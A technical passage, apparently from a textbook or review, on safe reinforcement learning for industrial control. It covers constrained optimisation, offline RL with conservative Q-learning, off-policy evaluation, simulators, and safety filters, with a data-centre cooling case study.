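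Operators usually have one piece of prior knowledge, the incumbent controller. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) proves that if the first policy is safe and each update can be corrected to stay within the limits, every later policy is safe too. A policy that imitates the incumbent is a natural starting point. But at BCOOLER's sites the incumbent itself broke some of the state constraints, so a policy that imitated it would not meet the proof's first condition. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines penalties with small updates to handle training that begins outside the limits.

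Other guarantees are mathematically exact but depend on estimates in practice. *Embedding Safety into RL* changes the measure of distance between policies so that each update can reach only safe ones, which in theory keeps the policy within the limits throughout training. But an algorithm has to estimate a policy's expected cost from a limited number of episodes, and the estimate can be wrong. The method reduced violations in the paper's experiments, but the paper doesn't claim that it eliminated them.

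Rare violations are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a policy overheats the room on one day in a thousand, and each update uses 30 days of data. In about 97% of updates, the data contain no overheating, so the estimated cost is zero and the multiplier falls. When the data include one bad day, the estimate is about 33 times too high. Examples of violations become even scarcer as the policy gets safer. Checking the result is also slow, because it takes about 300 consecutive days without a violation to be 95% confident that the daily probability of one is below 1%.

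All of these methods also rely on a correct cost signal. If a temperature sensor reads two degrees low, or the software records missing readings as zero cost, the multiplier falls and the policy moves toward or past the real limit, while the training log still shows the constraint as met.

### When no policy meets every limit

Most of the theory assumes that at least one policy satisfies all the limits, and the guarantee for Triple-Q requires one that satisfies them with a margin. Halving that margin multiplies the number of episodes the guarantee requires by at least 32. Real plants can lose the margin altogether, for instance in a heat wave.

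Suppose that hot weather raises the cost of the normal setting in the two-setting plant from 0 to 0.4. The limit is still 0.25, so no policy can meet it. The multiplier starts at 20 and rises every day because the cost always exceeds the limit. After five hot days the policy switches to the normal setting and stays there, which is the best it can do, but the multiplier keeps rising and reaches 92 after 100 hot days. When the weather cools, the multiplier falls by only 1 a day, so the plant stays at the normal setting for more than 70 days, using none of the cost the limit allows. Control engineers call this *windup* and prevent it in PID loops by capping the integral term. Capping the multiplier also prevents it, provided the cap is above the value needed to enforce the limit in ordinary weather.

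When limits conflict, the multipliers also determine which one the policy exceeds, and the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the choice of units. Suppose no policy can keep both the supply water temperature and the chillers' power within their limits, and the least bad policies exceed one by 0.5 °C or the other by 50 kW. With equal step sizes, the multiplier for power rises 100 times as fast, so the policy soon exceeds the temperature limit to reduce power. If the engineers had recorded power in megawatts, the policy would probably have exceeded the power limit instead. CPO's recovery step doesn't resolve such conflicts either, since Achiam's team used it with only one constraint.

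The operator should rank the limits before training and state which may be relaxed, and by how much. Engineers can also plot the Lagrange multiplier for each limit during training. A multiplier that keeps rising while its constraint cost stays level is a sign that the policy can't meet that limit, either because it conflicts with another limit or because the plant can't achieve it.

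## Learning from logs and simulators before going live

An operator who won't let a policy make its training mistakes on the plant can train it on records of past operation or in a simulator. *Offline RL* means learning from a fixed record without acting on the system. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a key challenge of offline RL is distribution shift, because the learned policy may lead to combinations of state and action that the record barely covers. A simulator can cover those combinations, but its predictions may be wrong.

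### What a well-run plant leaves in its logs

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a commercial data centre in China entirely on logged data. For one server room they had 20 months of logs, or about 180,000 records at five-minute intervals, whereas standard offline RL benchmarks often use a million records for much simpler tasks. The logs also covered only narrow ranges of fan speeds and valve openings, because the PID controllers had moved the cooling units as a group and the temperature setpoints seldom changed.

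It is harder to learn from the logs of a well-run system. If the room never overheated, the log can't show how slowly the fans can run before it does. The log also can't show what each setting does if the settings rarely changed, which is why the predictions of BCOOLER's first models didn't depend on the actions.

A network can also draw wrong conclusions about actions that the log does contain. Suppose operators speed up the fans whenever someone phones to say that a large computing job is about to start, and nobody records the call. In the log, fast fans come before rising temperatures, so a network may learn that fans heat the room. Rawat explains that this kind of error can be ruled out only if the recorded history accounts for why each action was chosen. An automatic controller meets this condition if the log includes all its inputs, but human operators often act on information that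 no sensor measures.

### How untried actions come to look good

Each Q-learning update takes the action, reward and next state from the log. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, uses the highest value the network gives to any possible next action. The network's values are guesses for actions the incumbent policy never took, because the log has no data on them.

Suppose ten untried settings are all as good as the usual one, and the network's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 kW. On average, the setting with the best estimate will seem about 1.5 kW better than it is. That excess enters the target for the previous state, and then the target for the state before that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 1.5 at every step adds up to about 150 in the estimated return.

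On a live system, a policy that overestimates the value of a setting would try it, get a disappointing reward and correct the estimate. A policy trained only on logs can't try the setting, so the error remains. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training for high $Q$ values can therefore draw the policy toward the actions whose values are wrong. More training on the same log doesn't help, because the log contains no examples of those actions.

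### Pessimism, step by step

Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of actions about which the data say little. The standard example is the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, conservative Q-learning (CQL). Its most common form trains $Q$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

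where $D$ is the log, $\pi_\beta$ gives the frequencies with which the incumbent chose each action, and $y$ is the usual target. The last term fits $Q$ to the logged outcomes. The first term pushes down the highest values in each state, whichever actions they belong to. The second pushes up the values of logged actions, so for an action that the incumbent took often, the two pushes roughly cancel. An action with a high value and no data behind it only gets the downward push.

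A simpler version of the penalty, which evaluates one fixed policy $\pi$, shows how large the correction is. If a table stores the values and each decision stands alone, the minimum is at

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the incumbent ran the fans at 60% speed in 95% of cases, using 100 kW, and at 40% speed in the other 5%, using 98 kW. Its average is 99.9 kW. A new policy that always uses 40% speed chooses it 1/0.05 = 20 times as often as the incumbent, so CQL estimates its value as −98 − 19$\alpha$. This is better than the incumbent's −99.9 only when $\alpha$ is below 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the estimate is −98.95, but at $\alpha = 1$ it is −117, and an engineer would reject the policy.

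Implementations often use a fixed $\alpha$ between 1 and 10, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, or adjust it automatically to keep a chosen gap between the values of logged and unlogged actions. Since $\alpha$ has the same units as the reward, a fixed value is meaningful only once engineers have decided how to scale the reward. Recording power in megawatts instead of kilowatts makes the same $\alpha$ a thousand times larger relative to the reward, which makes the learned policy more cautious.

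Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. On benchmark tasks, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. But the proof assumes that the incumbent sometimes took every action the new policy might take, which a rule-based controller doesn't do. Although the ratio is infinite for an action with no data, a neural network will still produce a value that depends on how it generalises from similar actions.

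The penalty also applies only in states that the log contains, but the new policy may steer the plant into others. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a penalty that only pushes value estimates down tends to push them too low. CQL reduces this problem by also pushing up the values of logged actions, but if $\alpha$ is too large, the new policy can still copy the existing one and save nothing.

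### A cooling policy trained only on logs

Each air-cooling unit in the Chinese data centre has a fan and a valve that admits cold water. A room with 11 units therefore needs 22 settings, which the policy of Zhan and colleagues chose every five minutes. Their reward has four weighted terms:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\left(1 + e^{T_n - \rho_T}\right) - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m - \beta_4 \sum_m \ln\left(1 + e^{L_m - \rho_L}\right)$$

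The first weighted term penalises the cube of fan speed $f_m$, because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed. The second penalises temperatures $T_n$ near or above the 25 °C limit $\rho_T$ in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air. The others penalise valve opening $o_m$ and the temperature $L_m$ of the air leaving each unit. The constant $r_0$ only keeps the reward positive.

The team set each weight to one divided by that term's average in the log, so that all four terms have a similar scale. This avoids guessing at weights and has the added benefit of producing a steep temperature penalty when past operation was cautious. For example, if every aisle had always been 3 °C below the limit, the temperature term at the limit would be 14 times its logged average. It is still a penalty rather than a hard limit, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not ensure safety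 in unusual conditions.

To get more out of narrow data, they built physical knowledge into a dynamics model. A graph neural network, which passes information only along specified connections, links each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it. The network converts states and actions into a compact internal description, $z_s$ and $z_a$. One model, $f$, predicts how $z_s$ changes over the next step. A second, $g$, starts from the later state and predicts the change backwards. Training penalises

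$$\left\| f(z_s, z_a) + g\left(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a\right) \right\|^2$$

which is zero when a step forward followed by a step back returns to the start. The team justifies this by time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics are the same with time running backwards. Heat in a server room only flows from warm to cold, so the principle doesn't apply literally. In practice the penalty makes two models check each other.

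The policy is then trained to maximise

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s) - a\right)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s, \pi(s))$$

with $Q$ calculated from the internal description. The middle term keeps the policy close to the logged action $a$, and this takes the place of CQL's penalty. The last term is the forward-and-back error for the action that the policy proposes. It steers the policy away from actions on which the two models disagree, even where the log has no examples. Before sending a command, the software averaged the policy's last five outputs. This prevents jerky control, but a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full.

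### What the live results measure

The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units per room, then six, then all of them. The table shows the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers.

| | PID | Policy, 4 units | Policy, 6 units | Policy, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32–4.42% | 3.62–3.68% | 3.63% | 3.40% |
| Room B | 6.03–6.04% | 5.16–5.19% | 5.06% | 4.85% |
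| Dates in 2024 | 5–6 May | 7–9 May | 23–29 September | Late October to November |

Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21% and recorded no violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation, though such a record provides little evidence about rare failures.

The September and autumn results use the PID days in May as their baseline, so other changes since May could explain part of the larger savings. The comparison from early May is better matched but covers only a few hours a day, on days chosen for their similar server load. The best evidence comes from Room B in summer, where the policy ran four units for 14 days and then PID ran them for 14. The policy used less cooling energy than PID at every level of server load.

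The savings also apply only to the units inside the rooms. They are about 5 kW in Room A and 7 kW in Room B, or roughly 1% of what the servers use. The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider, which could make the chillers work harder. The team found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps' speed or the temperature of the incoming water after the policy took over, but measuring the chillers' electricity use would be a more direct test.

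### What the testbed shows about each component

The operator would not have tolerated a failure in the production rooms, so Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They tested seven methods for six hours each at three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Their own method was the most efficient at every load and never exceeded the limit.

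CQL was among the methods that did poorly on temperature. The "conservative" in its name refers to how it lowers the estimated value of actions with little data, and it adds no separate penalty for heat. If the log contains warm operation and the reward favours it, CQL does nothing to discourage it.

The evidence for the individual components is thinner:

- The graph structure reduced prediction errors on Room B's log, especially several steps ahead. The paper doesn't test a policy without it.
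- The symmetry penalty also reduced prediction errors. On the testbed, policies with it used clearly less energy than policies without it, at both low and high load.
- Multiplying the weight on cold-aisle temperature by 5 or 10 did not cause violations. Energy use varied by about 5% in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise in a six-hour run.
- The paper reports no test without the term that keeps actions close to the log, which is the main protection against overrated actions.

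The testbed is also an easier problem. The policy there chose one setpoint instead of 22 settings, and the team deliberately varied the loads and settings while collecting its 61 days of data. Zhan and colleagues say this broader data makes the task more manageable for existing algorithms such as CQL. They designed their method for narrow logs, but on the narrow production logs they compared it only with PID. The live trial shows that the whole system worked in two rooms, but not that the symmetry penalty was the reason.

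### Estimating a policy's value from the log

Ideally, an operator would know how well a new policy performs before running it. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate this from the incumbent's log. The classic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to stretches of the log that happen to look like the new policy's behaviour:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) G^i$$

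Here $G^i$ is the return from stretch $i$. If the incumbent chose an action half as often as the new policy would, each example of that action counts double. The estimate is right on average, provided the incumbent sometimes took each action that the new policy takes.

Multiplying the ratios across steps makes the estimate unreliable. If the incumbent chose an action 5% of the time and the new policy always chooses it, the weight is 20 for one step and 3.2 million for five. On average, only one five-step stretch in 3.2 million would match the new policy, so a plant with five-minute steps would need about 150 years of logs to expect a single match. Almost every log therefore gives an estimate of zero, and a very rare one gives an extremely large number.

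Even small differences between the two policies make the estimate unusable over a day. If the incumbent took the new policy's preferred action 80% of the time, the weight per step is 1.25, but over 288 steps it reaches about $10^{28}$. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) states that, when there are many possible states, no method can avoid this exponential growth in general without further assumptions. A deterministic incumbent is worse, because it gave every action it didn't take a probability of zero, so the ratio is undefined and the log provides no estimate.

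One remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that moment. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the long product of ratios with a single ratio of how often each policy visits a state. This stops the weights from compounding, but it requires estimating how often a policy that has never run would visit each state. Neither remedy helps with actions that the incumbent policy never took.

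The other option is to fit a model or a value function to the log and use it to estimate how the new policy would perform, which again means guessing about untried actions. Such an evaluation can fail without warning, as in Rawat's pricing simulation, where it ranked six policies no better than chance.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) argues that off-policy evaluation could be very valuable in industrial plants, because they have plenty of historical data and trying untested policies there is costly. Plants do need such a method, but those run by fixed rules have the least suitable logs. The method works better for websites, because companies often choose actions there partly at random and record the probabilities.

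### Simulators that stand in for the plant

A simulator lets a policy try any action, even under weather and failures that the plant has never had. Meta uses one to train a policy that controls airflow in data centres cooled with outdoor air. The simulator is a physics model that explicitly describes the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from a recorded state, Meta tries different airflow setpoints in the simulator and trains the policy to imitate the ones with the best reward. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta says the temperature stayed within specification, but doesn't report how closely the simulator's predictions matched the measurements.

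*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies the heating network of a research factory in Germany, which has two gas-fired generators, a boiler and heat storage. Engineers had calibrated a simulator of the network against measurements, and over a two-day check its total electricity and gas figures were within 6% and 5% of the real ones.

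| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, live | RL, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in the simulator but raised them by 4% in the factory. The live tests lasted only three days each and started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost could be due to chance. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for the temperature shortfall, which was three times as large as under the rule-based controller.

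The simulator's totals were right to within 6%, but it could still be wrong about a particular behaviour. The policy constantly switched the heat storage between charging and discharging and never used the second generator, which is unlike anything the rules did. A policy that searches for the lowest simulated cost tends to find situations where the simulator is too optimistic, just as it finds actions whose value is overestimated in a log. Several calibrated parameters had already ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that they were compensating for something missing from the model.

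Engineers often try to narrow the gap between the simulator and the real system with *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values. This helps when the simulator has the wrong pump efficiency, but not when it leaves out a pipe.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps correcting its simulator with live sensor data. The system stores a collection of RL policies and tests candidates in the updated simulator, and experts verify them before they are used. In case studies on a real data-centre cooling system, it saved up to 4.09% of energy compared with conventional control. However, testing a policy in the same simulator used to train it can't reveal the simulator's mistakes.

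### Puffer: the same task with simulated and live data

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment on this question, run on the team's free television-streaming website, Puffer. A control program decides how heavily to compress each two-second piece of video. If it compresses too little, a slow connection can't keep up and the picture stalls. Puffer randomly assigned viewers to different control programs without telling them which one they had.

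| Program | How it decides | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | RL policy trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | MPC with a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 |

Pensieve had beaten the simple rule in its developers' tests. Here it stalled slightly less than the rule, by a difference within the margin of error, and had a worse picture. Fugu beat the rule on both measures, but it isn't an RL policy, because its network only predicts how long each piece will take to arrive and a conventional planner makes the decision. Pensieve also optimised for a high data rate instead of picture quality, and had less information. We can therefore learn little from comparing the two about where training data should come from.

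A cleaner test compared Fugu with a version trained on an emulated network that replayed recorded connections. On real viewers, the emulator-trained version did far worse than every other program. Pensieve improved when it was retrained on recordings from Puffer, but it remained significantly worse than the simple rule.

One reason realistic recordings aren't enough is that a recorded speed depends partly on what the old program requested (Alomar, 2022, *CausalSim*). Small files often download at lower speeds than large ones, so replaying a small file's speed for a program that requests larger files gives the wrong answer. CausalSim separates the connection's condition from the old program's choices by using the random assignment in Puffer's data, a kind of data most plants don't have. It reduced simulation errors by 53% and 61% compared with two other kinds of simulator.

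RL did better in later work. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, noticed that slow connections are rare in the recordings, so a policy gets little practice on the cases that matter most. They grouped the recordings by type and trained more often on the important groups. Gelato, the RL policy they trained this way in simulation, ran on Puffer for more than a year and had 78% fewer stalls than Fugu and a better picture. Training in simulation can therefore work, even though Pensieve failed. A cooling operator could likewise train more often on heat waves and sudden load changes, as long as the simulator handles them correctly.

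Puffer also shows why learning from live data alone would be slow. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of viewing data to distinguish two programs whose true performance differs by 15%. A site with thousands of viewers can collect that much data in weeks, but a single chiller plant can't.

### Offline learning in other plants

Recent industrial projects mostly use logs as a starting point. The process-engineering survey describes a controller for the acidity of an open-air algae reactor. It first learned to imitate a PID controller from recorded runs, then adjusted itself daily on the real reactor, and it followed the target more closely with less control effort. In another case, a variant of CQL learned temperature control for a distillation column from records of manual operation before engineers tuned it online. Both started close to the existing way of running the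 plant and learned about new actions on the plant.

Engineers can try unusual settings on computer processors with little harm, so they can make the training data as varied as they like. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) trains a controller for processor power on data collected beforehand from arbitrary policies. In live tests, the controller reduced energy use substantially, with a tolerable loss of speed. Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline RL on their heating network to depend less on the simulator, though they would then depend on how varied the factory's past operation was.

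### Evidence to ask for before the first live action

No test on logs or in a simulator gives a reliable figure for the savings on a particular plant. Such tests can still rule out bad policies cheaply, and an operator should ask for several of them:

- A count, for each range of conditions, of how often the log contains settings close to those the policy proposes. Where the count is near zero, any predicted benefit is a guess, and the engineers should either narrow the policy's range or mark it as untested.
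- Prediction errors on months that the model didn't train on, reported separately for the hours after a setting changed. A model can score well on average by predicting that nothing will change.
- The incumbent's own results in the simulator, next to its measured results. If the simulator is wrong about the old controller by more than the new one is supposed to save, the predicted saving means little.
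- Results in a second simulator, or at least in one with altered parameters, that played no part in training.
- For any importance-weighted estimate, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ are the weights. If a year of data shrinks to three effective examples, the operator has no estimate.
- A comparison with a well-tuned simple rule, since that is what Pensieve failed to beat.
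- The policy's proposals for recent real data, without carrying them out, including the hottest week and the last equipment failure. Zhan and colleagues inspected their policies in this way before giving them control. An engineer who knows the plant can spot a proposal to slow the fans during a heat wave, even when every average looks good.

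## Checking and correcting each action before it is carried out

A policy that passes every test on logs and in simulators may still propose a harmful action on the real plant. A safety filter between the policy and the equipment lets an action through only if it predicts no harm, and otherwise blocks or replaces the action. The filter can enforce a limit at every step, whereas Lagrangian training limits averages. Kushwaha and colleagues note that per-step limits are hard to learn, so engineers often enforce them from outside the policy. BCOOLER used a filter of this kind to check each candidate action.

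The main types differ in how much knowledge of the plant they require, and each guarantee holds only if that knowledge is correct.

| Filter | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | No model | Each command, and each change in it, stays within fixed bounds |
| Action masking | A rule for which actions are forbidden in each state | The policy never takes a forbidden action |
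| Shield | A finite model of everything that could happen | Nothing in the model can lead to a violation |
| Linear safety layer | An estimate of each setting's effect over one step | The next reading is within its limit |
| Control barrier function | A one-step model and a formula for a set of safe states | The plant never leaves that set |
| Predictive filter | A model for many steps and a small set of states known to be safe | A safe path back always exists |

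### Limits on the command itself

A range limit clips each command to fixed bounds, such as 40 to 52 °F for a chiller setpoint. A rate limit restricts the change from one command to the next. With a limit of 1 °F per step, if the policy outputs 50 °F when the setpoint is 44 °F, the setpoint rises only to 45 °F. Neither limit involves predicting a command's effects, so a room can overheat even when every command is within bounds.

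A rate limit can also delay a necessary response. If the load suddenly rises and the setpoint has to fall from 50 to 42 °F, the same limit makes the drop take eight steps, or 40 minutes. It makes sense to allow faster changes toward more cooling than toward less.

When the policy chooses from a list of actions, software can first remove the forbidden ones, which is called *action masking*. For example, an autoscaler that must keep at least three servers has no option to remove one when only three are running. Continuous settings have no such list, so the filter has to replace a bad action with another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks masking against three kinds of replacement: the nearest safe action, a randomly chosen safe action and a fail-safe action.

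### Shields computed from a formal model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) derives the list of permitted actions from a formal model. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The policy is trained to save heating energy within these rules.

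The software treats the problem as a game. Every second, the environment can pick any flows within those ranges, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The software finds all the states from which the controller can make sure it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

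For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and it may let in 6 litres in that time while nothing flows out, raising the level from 93 litres to 99. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the valve could not then be closed in time.

The game has 602 states and leaves out the heater, whose energy use can remain unknown because it doesn't affect the water level. Shields are therefore practical when a few simple quantities determine safety. A small, accurate model is much harder to write for a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures.

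The guarantee holds only while the plant behaves as the model allows. If higher pressure in the supply pipe raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The method counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

### The linear safety layer

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a filter for continuous settings that learns the plant's response from data. It predicts the next value of a constrained reading as $c + g^\top a$, where $c$ is the current reading, $a$ is the list of settings, and $g$ is the estimated effect of one unit of each setting. A small neural network calculates $g$ from the current state.

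The filter looks for the action $a^*$ that is closest to the proposed $a$ and keeps the prediction at or below the limit $C$. The shortest way to lower the prediction is to move directly against $g$, so $a^* = a - \lambda g$ for some $\lambda$. Setting the new prediction equal to $C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$a^* = a - \left[\frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\right]_+ g$$

The bracket with the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, so an action with a safe prediction passes unchanged.

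Suppose a room is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and each unit of action reduces cooling enough to warm the room by an estimated 0.5 °C over the next step. The policy outputs an action of 4, which is predicted to warm the room to 26 °C, 1 °C over the limit. The bracket is 1/0.5² = 4, so the correction is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the filter cuts the action from 4 to 2. If the true effect is 0.7 °C per unit, the room will still exceed the limit, reaching 25.4 °C.

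A larger underestimate can disable the filter. With an estimated effect of 0.05, the prediction is 24.2 °C and the proposed action of 4 passes unchanged. If the true effect is 0.5, the room reaches 26 °C. BCOOLER's first models, whose predictions often didn't depend on the actions, would have failed in this way. Dalal's team found that low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good filter. Holding one random action fixed through each training episode produced more accurate predictions than choosing a new random action at every step, but the filter worked less well.

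The simplest protection is to assume the largest plausible effect. At 0.7 °C per unit, the filter cuts the action to 1.43 units. The room then reaches 25 °C if the effect is 0.7, but only 24.7 °C if it is 0.5, in which case the margin leaves 0.3 °C unused.

The formula also holds only when no more than one limit matters at a time. It calculates a correction for each limit and applies the one with the largest $\lambda$, which may break another limit. A plant with many interacting limits, such as the 24 in BCOOLER, needs a numerical solver. The "closest" action also depends on the units. Expressing fan speed in percent instead of as a fraction changes which setting is adjusted most.

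Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay away from walls. No violations occurred with the layer in any of the ten training runs per task, but many occurred when the reward penalised them instead. The layer used limits slightly inside the real ones, which gave it room to overcome inertia. For example, the ball had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9 when the walls were at 0 and 1.

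But the count of zero excludes an earlier stage, in which the model learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended early if the actions broke a limit. Few operators could collect such data on a live plant.

### States with no way out

An action can be safe for the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a room warms by 0.3 °C per five-minute step while its chiller is off, and a restarted chiller has no effect for four steps. The room is at 24 °C and the limit is 25 °C. A filter that checks only the next step lets the policy switch the chiller off, because it predicts 24.3 °C. It restarts the chiller only when the room reaches 24.9 °C and the next prediction is 25.2 °C. The room then keeps warming for four steps and reaches 26.1 °C.

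By then no command could have helped. With the chiller off, the room is recoverable only up to 23.8 °C, because it will warm by another 1.2 °C after the restart command. A filter therefore has to keep the plant inside a *recoverable set*, a set of states where every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the plant in the set.

Reachability analysis computes the largest such set by working backward from the violations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid for three quantities has a million points, but a grid for BCOOLER's 50 readings would have $10^{100}$.

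A *control barrier function* avoids that computation if an engineer can supply a formula $b(x)$ that is at least zero throughout a recoverable set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the filter requires

$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_t)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the first room example, $b$ can be the remaining margin, 25 °C minus the temperature. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the same condition as in the linear safety layer. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the room may use up only half of its margin in each step, so the filter cuts the action to 1 instead of 2. If the true effect is 0.7, the room reaches 24.7 °C and then approaches 25 °C without crossing it. In this example the filter tolerates a true effect up to twice the estimate, but the plant takes longer to reach an efficient temperature near the limit.

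The same $b$ would fail for the chiller because it doesn't include the restart time. While the chiller is off, the margin must be measured from 23.8 °C. Such corrections are easy to find in a toy example but generally hard to find for nonlinear systems, and the resulting set is usually smaller than the largest safe one.

A *predictive safety filter* plans a way back instead of computing the whole set in advance. At each step it solves

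$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1,\dots,x_{N-1} \text{ within limits and } x_N \in S_f$$

where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the states that the model predicts. The plant carries out $u_0$, which equals the proposed action $a$ if a safe plan can start with it. The other commands are a backup plan. They lead to $S_f$, a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely, for example a cool room with every chiller running. At 24 °C, the plan to switch the chiller off and restart it one step later would reach 25.5 °C, so the filter refuses. It agrees only at or below 23.5 °C.

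If the solver finds no new plan at the next step, the filter follows the rest of the old one. Both *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) rely on this rule. If the model is right, the filter always has a valid plan.

*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler version that simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The existing controller is a natural choice for the backup. The filter then needs only a simulator that can predict whether that controller would keep the plant within its limits if it took over after the proposed action. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) adds that a backup plan may also end in states that the system has already visited safely. This would suit a plant with years of logs but no mathematically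 proven safe set.

Model errors add up along a plan, so robust versions tighten the limits further at each step. If the limit is 25 °C and each step can add 0.1 °C of error, a simple version keeps the planned temperature at or below 24.9 °C after one step and 24.5 °C after five. The chiller could then be switched off only at or below 23 °C.

### A shield for prices and capacity in a GPU cloud

Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, tested a filter on a simulated cloud service that rents out graphics processors (GPUs). The policy sets a price and a capacity target. Some customers stop sending work when the queue gets long, but others keep sending it regardless of the delay. If these patient customers alone send more work than the GPUs can finish, the backlog grows without end. The shield therefore requires

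$$\Lambda_0(P) \le (1-\zeta)\,\mu S$$

where $\Lambda_0(P)$ is the work that patient customers send at price $P$, $S$ is the capacity in operation, $\mu$ is the work one unit of capacity finishes per step, and $\zeta$ is a safety margin of 5%.

With the paper's customer data, $\Lambda_0(P)$ is $5.6/P - 0.5$ at all permitted prices, and $\mu$ is 0.8. If two units of capacity are running, the right-hand side is 1.52, so the shield raises any price below about 2.77. With one unit, the minimum price is 4.44. With less than about 0.57 units running, even the highest permitted price of 6 is too low, so the shield sets that price and requests full capacity.

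The researchers trained one Q-learning policy with the shield and one without it, for 8,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The shield reduced the number of rule-breaking steps executed to zero. The average return in evaluation was 339 with the shield and 31 without it.

The absence of violations mostly confirms that the software enforced its own rule. The number of crashes (episodes in which the backlog reached its maximum) is a more independent measure. Yan and colleagues report that the shield greatly reduced crashes, but don't claim that it eliminated them. They also don't compare the policy with a fixed price and capacity that satisfy the same rule, so it is unclear how much of the return of 339 comes from learning.

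In another test, the value that customers placed on the service tripled for 30 steps. Without a shield, the policy let the backlog grow toward its maximum. With one, the backlog stayed bounded and the system recovered. But the shield used the tripled values, and a real cloud would first have to detect the change. With the old values and two units of capacity, the shield would have accepted a price of 2.77. Patient customers would then have sent about 5.6 units of work per step to GPUs that could finish only 1.6.

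### Correcting cooling actions with physics

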